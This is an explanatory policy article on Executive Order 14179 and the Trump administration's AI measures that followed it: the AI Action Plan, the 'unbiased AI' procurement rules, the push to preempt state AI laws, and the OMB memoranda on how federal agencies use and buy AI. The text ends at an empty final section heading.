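# Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and Its Mandates

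## What does the order say, and what did it replace?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on federal artificial intelligence (AI) policy, on January 23, 2025, three days into his second term. He declared American "global AI dominance" to be national policy, gave officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving it, and ordered a review of all actions federal agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110, the AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. He also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. The official text, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is two pages long, compared with 36 for Biden's order.

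### The force of an executive order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that American law accepts the power as an inherent part of the office. An order has the force of law only where the president draws on authority from the Constitution or Congress, and it remains in force until a later president, Congress or a court undoes it.

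Presidents often reverse their predecessors' executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how Bill Clinton in 1993, George W. Bush in 2001 and Barack Obama in 2009 each reversed policy on the notices about union rights that federal contractors must post.

A president can use an executive order to direct the officials who work for him, but not to amend a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. If an agency issued a regulation through formal rulemaking, it generally has to go through rulemaking again to remove it. Even where a president has wide latitude, an order may not achieve its aim. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Obama's order on closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. A president can put duties on private companies only if a statute delegates that power, and Biden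 relied on two such statutes in his AI order.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. The order opens with eight principles, including safety, competition, civil rights and privacy, then gives agencies a long series of tasks with deadlines.

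The part that bore most directly on AI companies was section 4.2. There Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for the sake of national defense, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. A developer had to report on

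- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and the measures it had taken in response.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Section 4.2 did not create a licensing system, so companies did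 not need the government's approval to train or release a model.

Biden used a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover cloud providers. He told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

Work on testing and standards went mainly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards. NIST had 270 days to produce guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and on secure software development, along with procedures for developers to use in red-teaming. It also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools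 for checking whether models could generate nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. Each agency would appoint a Chief AI Officer to promote AI and manage its risks. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies would have to follow minimum practices, which could include consulting the public, checking data quality, looking for discriminatory effects, telling people that AI was in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions. He also discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI. OMB carried out these instructions in memoranda M-24-10, on use, and M-24-18, on purchasing. Legislation also supported some of this work. The yearly public inventory of agencies' AI uses, for instance, is based on the Advancing American AI Act, so a president could not abolish it by revoking an order.

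Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to the guidance on high-risk government uses and to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs.

### The case against Biden's order

Trump began campaigning against Biden's order within about two months of its signing. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

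JD Vance, then Trump's running mate, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation, according to Fortune (2024). Improve the News, a compilation of candidates' statements, quotes him in July 2024 arguing that AI regulations would make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Critics also warned that strict rules could make the United States lose its lead over China, the Washington Examiner reported. Technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree".

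Executive Order 14110 supports some of these charges better than others. A new company training models well below 10^26 operations did not have to report under the general threshold, so Vance's point is weak as a description of section 4.2. It is stronger as a worry about what might follow, because Biden had also told officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

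On ideology, Biden's order did make equity a guiding principle and instruct agencies to look for disparate impacts. Whether that is radical is a political judgment. The censorship charge has the weakest basis. The closest provision asked OMB for recommendations on safeguards against "misleading" and "inflammatory" output from generative AI, and it concerned the government's own systems.

### Which order revoked it

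Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, a general list of Biden-era actions that he wanted to end. Many accounts wrongly credit Executive Order 14179 with the revocation. The AI order is the 59th of the list's 78 entries, at section 2(ggg). The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) includes a letter of March 17, 2025 in which Trump told the Speaker of the House that Executive Order 14148 had revoked the AI order. The editorial notes to the U.S. Code, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces, also identify Executive Order 14148 as the revoking order.

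The confusion about what Executive Order 14179 revoked starts in its own text. Its purpose section says "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", yet no later clause revokes anything. Section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which implies that the revocation had already happened. Trump added to the confusion in a December 2025 order on state AI laws, where he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The OECD's database of national AI policies (2026) dates Executive Order 14179 to January 20 and lists among its provisions the immediate revocation of Biden's order "and all actions taken under it".

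Revoking an executive order ends the president's instructions, but the memoranda, guidelines and regulations that agencies have already issued remain in place until someone changes them. Trump also did not revoke every Biden order on AI in January 2025. Executive Order 14141, on building AI infrastructure, remained in force until July 23, 2025, when he revoked it in a separate order.

Trump ordered two reviews of actions taken under the revoked orders. In Executive Order 14148, he told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review actions taken under all the revoked orders on the list. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he assigned the review of the AI-related actions to three other officials. Neither order specifies how the two reviews relate.

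### What Executive Order 14179 declares

The first three sections contain no instructions. Section 1, which states the order's purpose, credits American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and asserts that keeping the lead requires AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Section 2 makes it policy to sustain and enhance American AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The phrase "human flourishing" comes from the party platform, but the platform's other phrase, "free speech", does not appear.

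The line about ideological bias has no operative effect in this order, though it drew attention. Trump did not define bias or an engineered agenda, or tell any official to test for either. The phrase is also absent from the sections that give officials instructions. When officials write the plan, review old actions or revise the memoranda, they must measure their work against "the policy set forth in section 2", which does not mention bias. Trump returned to the subject in a separate order in July 2025, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his AI actions.

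Section 3 adopts the federal definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which Biden had also used. The definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It is broad enough that a simple statistical model that scores applications can qualify, as can a chatbot.

The government has since adopted a new term for artificial intelligence without changing what it covers. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which is meant "to replace the term" artificial intelligence, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" in new official documents as far as the law permits.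 It adds that the term covers the same technologies as the existing definition, and that earlier statutes, regulations and presidential actions keep their wording. Changing what the term covers would require Congress, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

### What it commands

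Sections 4 and 5 contain all the assignments.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Science adviser, AI and crypto adviser, national security adviser | Develop an action plan to achieve the section 2 policy and submit it to the president | 180 days: July 22, 2025 |
| 5(a) | The same three, with agency heads | Review actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that conflict with the policy or obstruct it | Start "immediately"; no end date |
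| 5(a) | Agency heads | Suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so | None |
| 5(b) | OMB director, with the science adviser | Revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 as necessary to fit the policy | 60 days: March 24, 2025 |

OMB issued its replacement memoranda on April 3, ten days late. The order gave the three advisers until July 22 to submit a plan to the president. The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, so the advisers may have met their deadline.

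The review required officials to identify anything that "is or may be" inconsistent with the policy, so even a possible conflict counted. Agency heads then had to act only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which left them discretion and kept the normal procedures for changing regulations in place. If a change would take time, they had to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed. Trump did not require anyone to publish the results.

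Eric Gastfriend, who directed the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that the order was "a placeholder" until the administration could develop a full strategy. The description fits, because the order leaves nearly every substantive question to the plan and the revised memoranda. Gastfriend also said that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the repeal that Monday.

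Trump assigned the work to offices rather than to named people. In January 2025 his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto was David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Trump had chosen Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, usually called the science adviser. Michael Waltz, a former congressman from Florida, was national security adviser. The duties pass to whoever next holds each office. Waltz left his post in May 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had taken it over by the time the plan was due.

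The order assigns all of these tasks to federal officials. AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to government. The order does not require companies to report, test or change anything. It could still affect them indirectly, through the terms on which agencies buy AI or through the removal of rules that had bound companies.

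Section 6 closes the order with general provisions nearly identical to ones Biden had used. The order leaves agencies' statutory powers intact, and officials must carry it out within existing law and available funds. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so neither a company that wanted an old rule gone nor a citizen who wanted it kept could use the order to sue the agency. Either could still challenge a later agency decision under another law, such as the statutes that govern rulemaking.

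## What came of the action plan, the review and the call for unbiased AI?

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, and within 13 months agencies had at least partly carried out more than half of its recommendations. Much less is publicly documented about the review of actions taken under Executive Order 14110. The phrase "ideological bias" had no operative effect in the January order, but freedom from such bias became a condition for selling language models to the government.

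### How the advisers wrote the plan

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, began by asking the public what the plan should contain. The request appeared on February 6, 2025, as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), and comments closed on March 15. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, counts 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. The White House (2025) released the responses in April.

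Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan. It came out on July 23, one day after the 180-day deadline for submitting it to the president.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. By the count of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, it contains 103 recommendations. They range widely:

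- **Permits:** extend FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits on large projects, to all eligible data centers and the power plants that serve them.
- **Exports:** invite groups of companies to propose packages of American chips, models and software for sale to allies.
- **Interpretability:** start a research program, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), on understanding how AI systems work inside, controlling them, and making them resist attack.
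- **Evaluation:** test frontier models, the most capable ones, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, would lead this work with the developers.
- **Biosecurity:** require institutions with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforce the rule.

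The order contained no instructions on AI safety, so the last three items went beyond what Trump had specifically asked for. The advisers justified the interpretability program on national security grounds. They wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, welcomed that discussion and expected the proposed research to help secure frontier models.

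The plan does not bind agencies, but the IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that the three executive orders Trump signed alongside it do. Those orders cover data center permits, AI exports and bias in language models.

### What agencies have carried out

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked each recommendation against the public record up to August 27, 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33, though some of that work may not be public. A recommendation could count as "completed" when an agency issued a document or set up a program, so the count measures administrative activity better than it measures results.

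Agencies quickly gave their own staff access to AI. The advisers had recommended giving access to frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, launched USAi, a free platform where agencies can test chatbots and coding tools. The Pentagon launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, that December. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *One Year Later*, the Pentagon reported in June 2026 that GenAI.mil had passed 1.5 million users.

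CAISI has also built a working evaluation program. It published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary study of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use these findings when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. The center's review does not mention the DARPA interpretability program, so the status of that recommendation is unclear.

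Agencies have mostly set up procedures for infrastructure and exports. Two data center projects, in Richmond and in Ohio, have entered the FAST-41 process, but the Wilson Center found no completed data center or shorter permitting time that it could attribute to the plan. By late August 2026, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its export program but had not publicly named any package it would support. The Wilson Center also found no new government-wide enforcement system for DNA synthesis.

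In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft rule on AI chip exports to other agencies for review. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* reports that the department filed the draft under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". The rule would have restricted chip exports to anywhere in the world without American approval. Commerce withdrew it on March 13, and an administration official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

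### What happened to the actions under Biden's order

The administration does not appear to have published a list of what the section 5 review found, and Trump had not required one. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists his AI orders and fact sheets up to June 2026, and none has a title that suggests a report on the review. The action plan contains no findings either. In it, the advisers instead proposed a broader search, led by OMB, for any federal rule or guidance that unnecessarily hinders AI. OSTP asked the public for examples in September 2025.

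The parallel review under Executive Order 14148 adds to the uncertainty. Trump gave the two officials in charge 45 days to send him a list of further Biden-era orders and memoranda to rescind, but the order does not call for them to publish the list. As a result, researchers can trace what became of individual actions but often can't tell whether either review caused the change.

| Action that followed Executive Order 14110 | Known outcome |
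|---|---|
| OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Rescinded and replaced in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Kept, with a new name and revised priorities |
| Proposed reporting rule for large models | Not final in November 2024; probably left to lapse |
| NIST guidance on generative AI | Unclear |
| Screening framework for synthetic DNA | Still applied in August 2026 |
| Pilot program giving researchers access to computing power | Kept and continued |

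The reporting rule, which the Commerce Department proposed on September 11, 2024, would have made Biden's disclosure requirements for AI companies permanent. According to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies above the thresholds in Biden's order would have had to report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November 2024, lists the rule as unfinished.

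It is not clear what Commerce did with the proposal after that, but the department most likely let it lapse. A proposed rule creates no duties, so Commerce did not need to rescind anything to keep the requirement from taking effect. Trump had also revoked the order that called for the proposal, and the action plan does not mention reviving it.

The administration has since preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies. It announced an accord with the industry on September 29, 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On December 3, company leaders and the heads of the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting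 Semafor, reports that one goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding, whereas Commerce could have enforced a final reporting rule.

The AI Safety Institute changed less. According to MeriTalk, the government set it up within NIST immediately after Biden signed his order, to write guidance for industry and test frontier models before release. By the time the plan came out, it had become CAISI, which dropped "safety" from the name, but its work still includes testing models for dangerous capabilities. The advisers also gave it a new task, evaluating Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

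The advisers recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST published that framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed his order, so it fell outside the section 5 review. The Wilson Center does not report a revised version. The guidance that NIST wrote under Biden's order, including its advice on generative AI, does not appear in the plan. Trump's revocation of that order did not withdraw the guidance, but NIST may have changed it since.

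The administration did not treat everything done under Biden's order as an obstacle to AI dominance. Two less prominent programs that grew out of the order survived. The advisers proposed to strengthen the screening framework for synthetic DNA and to build on the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which shares computing power and data with researchers. The Wilson Center reports that the resource has now supported more than 600 research teams.

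### From "ideological bias" to contract terms

Trump gave the phrase "ideological bias" some content on July 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319. It covers large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
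- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Because of the exception for judgments that the user can see, a vendor can comply with the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, without proving that its model has no slant. Trump told OMB to let vendors do this by disclosing the instructions, specifications or evaluations that shape a model's answers.

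OMB had 120 days to write guidance, which made it due on November 20. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 three weeks late, on December 11, after the office had held listening sessions with industry (Government Executive, 2025). The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

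The memo applies to any LLM an agency procures, including one built into a larger software product. It does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it there where practicable. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which states what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests;
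- tutorials or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can also request the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), details of content filters, and the results of bias tests. It can ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

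The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* makes the memo sound stricter than it is. The memo lists bias tests only among the additional items that agencies may request, so a vendor can meet the minimum requirements without measuring political bias.

The sanctions are stronger. Vought told agencies to treat the requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, which gives them grounds to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor must then pay for taking the model out of service. From December 11, 2025, new solicitations had to include the terms, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. Where practicable, they must also add the terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. The memo expires after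 two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter that added the memo's requirements to its procurement rules. There is little public evidence of how agencies enforce these requirements in individual contracts, or of whether any vendor has lost business because of them.

### Can the government require neutrality?

One objection is that nobody can measure neutrality well enough to write it into a contract. Vought's only example of a bias test is "prompt pairs" on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then against it, and compare how readily the model complies and how thorough each answer is. Someone has to choose the topics and decide what equal treatment means. Where the evidence strongly favors one side, treating both sides equally could conflict with the truth-seeking principle. Vought did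 not set a benchmark or a passing score that would resolve these questions.

Trump cited three incidents in the order, without naming the models, and did not rely on a systematic test either. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third incident, a model's response was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These examples support the claim that a developer's choices can distort a model's output, but they do not show how common the problem is or that it has affected government work. Two of them also concern images, while the order's binding terms cover language models.

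Merve Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to weak scrutiny. The memo's text supports both points. Vendors supply the model cards and any bias results, the memo does not require an independent check, and agencies can leave an existing contract unchanged until they want to extend it.

Another objection is that the government would be choosing which viewpoints a model may express. Trump's definition of DEI lends this some support because it includes "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Scholars study several of these subjects, and a model that accurately summarized research on unconscious bias could satisfy the first principle and still seem to fall under that definition. Vought's shorter wording reduces the problem, but his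 memo cannot amend the order it implements.

The administration answers that it is acting as a customer. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. He also told OMB to avoid excessive detail and let vendors comply in different ways. The customer argument is a good reply to the charge of direct censorship, because companies can still sell the public models that the government would reject. It is less convincing about indirect pressure. A developer that finds it expensive to maintain separate versions may adjust its main product to suit federal buyers, and the risk of having to pay for a model's removal gives it a reason to be cautious.

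For now, the minimum terms mainly require vendors to disclose information. This is less than the order's language about truth and neutrality suggests, and a company that already publishes a model card and usage policy has little more to disclose. The principles are vague enough that an agency could still use its discretion to press a vendor about particular answers.

### The extension to state laws

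Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, on December 11, 2025, the same day Vought issued M-26-04. In its opening section, he cited Executive Order 14179 as the start of his effort to remove barriers to American AI leadership and repeated its goal of sustaining and enhancing AI dominance. The January order had dealt only with federal policy, but in December he also treated state laws as barriers and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

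Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that impede innovation and tied some federal funding to states' policies. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to start actions to preempt, or override, conflicting state rules on disclosure and on altering models' output, according to Holland & Knight's *Trump's Second-Term Executive Orders (2025–2026)*. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.

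Some of this came from the action plan, in which Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio had proposed weighing a state's AI rules in funding decisions and asking the Federal Communications Commission to examine state laws. But they had also written that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. Trump's order was more confrontational, and came after bipartisan opposition had defeated attempts in Congress to override state AI laws.

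Trump also asked Kratsios and Sacks to recommend legislation for a national standard. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that Kratsios avoided details when he appeared before a House subcommittee in January 2026. The administration sent Congress its proposal in March, asking lawmakers to override some state AI laws but leave states specified powers over child protection, zoning, their own purchasing and public services.

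## How do the two OMB memoranda work, and what changed from Biden's?

OMB could rewrite Biden's two memoranda but not drop them, because two statutes require guidance of this kind. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022, repeats that requirement and also requires OMB to make sure AI contracts follow the guidance. The replacements, both dated April 3, 2025, are M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing.

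The guidance draws on principles from Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, near the end of his first term. The order sets nine principles for the government's own AI, including that it should be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable, regularly monitored and transparent. Biden never revoked that order, and Congress told OMB in 2022 to draw on its principles, as Friedler and Selbst (2025) explain in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. The explicit instruction to set minimum safeguards came from Biden's Executive Order 14110. OMB kept a set of safeguards even though Trump had revoked that order.

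### Whom M-25-21 covers, and by when

M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies to all executive agencies, including independent regulators. It does not cover AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow its safeguards, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses of AI in a public inventory. The memo covers research only if the purpose is to build an application for an agency.

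The memo uses the definition of AI from a 2019 defense law instead of the one in Executive Order 14179. The definition includes any system that learns from data, and Vought adds that no system is too simple to qualify. Software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify.

| Deadline | Duty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 | Name or retain a Chief AI Officer | Every agency |
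| July 2, 2025 | Convene an AI governance board | Large agencies |
| September 30, 2025 | Publish an AI strategy | Large agencies |
| September 30, 2025 | Publish a plan for complying with the memo | Every agency |
| December 29, 2025 | Update internal policies and write one on generative AI | Every agency |
| April 3, 2026 | Put safeguards in place for high-impact AI | Every agency outside the intelligence community |

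"Large agencies" here are those that the law requires to have a chief financial officer. Their strategies must identify barriers to using AI and explain how the agency will remove them.

The Chief AI Officer promotes AI within the agency, advises its head, keeps the use case inventory and tracks high-impact uses. In a large agency, the deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the governance board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. The board must include people responsible for privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity and legal advice. But Vought told agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of individual systems.

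### Which uses are high-impact

The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI. A use falls into this category when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
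- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

Whether a use is high-impact depends on what the agency does with the output, so the same software can be high-impact in one office and not in another. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision.

Vought also listed 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include patient risk assessment, facial recognition by law enforcement, immigration risk assessments, eligibility for benefits, and federal hiring and firing. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must publish a summary of each determination that a use is not high-impact, as far as the law allows.

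### The seven safeguards

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum risk management practices:

1. **Testing before deployment.** The agency tests the system against expected real-world outcomes and plans how to reduce risks. If it cannot see the vendor's code or data, it can query the system and check the answers.
2. **Impact assessment.** The agency documents the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
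3. **Monitoring.** The agency keeps checking for declining performance and for harm, including possible violations of civil rights law.
4. **Training.** The people who operate the system learn how to interpret its output and manage its risks.
5. **Human oversight.** The agency makes people accountable for the use and, where practicable, builds in a fail-safe.
6. **Appeals.** People affected by a decision can get a timely human review and contest the result, "when appropriate".
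7. **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment on the use, where appropriate, and the agency takes their comments into account.

A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must conclude that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

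Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Vought did not say how large or how long a pilot may be. During a pilot, the agency must still let people opt in or out when possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. Unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies, an agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet the requirements.

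### A patient risk score as an example

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calculates a Care Assessment Needs score for veterans in its health system. As Friedler and Selbst note, VA's inventory describes the score as a set of logistic regression models. Such a model multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds the results to get a total, *z*. It converts this total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a total of −2 gives about 12 percent.

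VA requires an impact assessment and a risk mitigation plan before any high-impact system is used, according to Air Force Times. VA's inventory also records testing, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes and appeals for the systems in use. The steps below illustrate how the memo would apply to the risk score and do not describe VA's actual decisions.

1. The models learned their weights from data, so they count as AI despite their simplicity.
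2. Patient risk assessment is on the presumed list, so VA would start by treating the score as high-impact.
3. If nurses offered extra care to every patient above a cutoff, the score would be a principal basis for deciding who got help. If doctors saw it only as a minor item in a full medical record, an official could document why it did not meet the definition.
4. Before using a high-impact score, VA would run it on records that the models had not learned from and compare the predictions with what happened to those patients. It would also complete the impact assessment and train the staff who use the score.
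5. Once the score was in use, VA would keep comparing predictions with outcomes. A patient whom the program passed over could ask a person to review the decision, where VA considered an appeal appropriate.
6. If the predictions became unreliable and VA could not correct them, it would have to stop using the score.

The test is harder to apply to a chatbot, because staff can use the same one for almost anything. Shortening a memo with it involves no decision about a patient, but a clinician who relies on its suggestion for a treatment may be making one. VA did not identify two such tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, as high-impact, according to the department's inspector general, VA OIG (2026). The department's own guidance warned that generative AI could significantly harm veterans' privacy and safety.

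### How M-25-22 puts the rules into contracts

M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025. It also covers older contracts if an agency uses an option to extend them after that date. Common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, are exempt. So is AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, though agencies must consider whether to ask the contractor to disclose it.

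**American AI.** Agencies should buy American and maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law permits. Vought did not define an American AI product or set a quota. He cited Executive Order 14179 for this policy, but the order contains no purchasing preference.

To limit dependence on one vendor, contracts must include terms that keep the cost of switching down. An agency might require the vendor to transfer knowledge to a successor, provide data and models in a portable form, or disclose its prices and licensing terms.

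Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial or public AI on an agency's non-public data, or on output produced from that data, unless the agency explicitly consents.

**High-impact uses.** Where practicable, an agency must disclose in the solicitation if it plans a high-impact use or is reasonably likely to have one during the contract. The contract must ensure compliance with the seven practices. It must also let the agency test the system regularly, and any independent evaluation should use data that the vendor cannot see. These terms matter because an agency may need information from the vendor to complete an impact assessment. For language models, M-26-04 later added the terms on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

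The two memos define high-impact AI slightly differently. M-25-21 uses "a principal basis", while a footnote in M-25-22 uses "the primary basis". The footnote is narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. If a nurse gave equal weight to a risk score and a patient interview, the score could be a principal basis for the decision but not the primary one. The footnote is presented as repeating M-25-21's definition, so the difference is probably a drafting error and M-25-21's wording should prevail. A contracting officer who relied on the footnote could still leave out terms that the agency would need.

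### What changed

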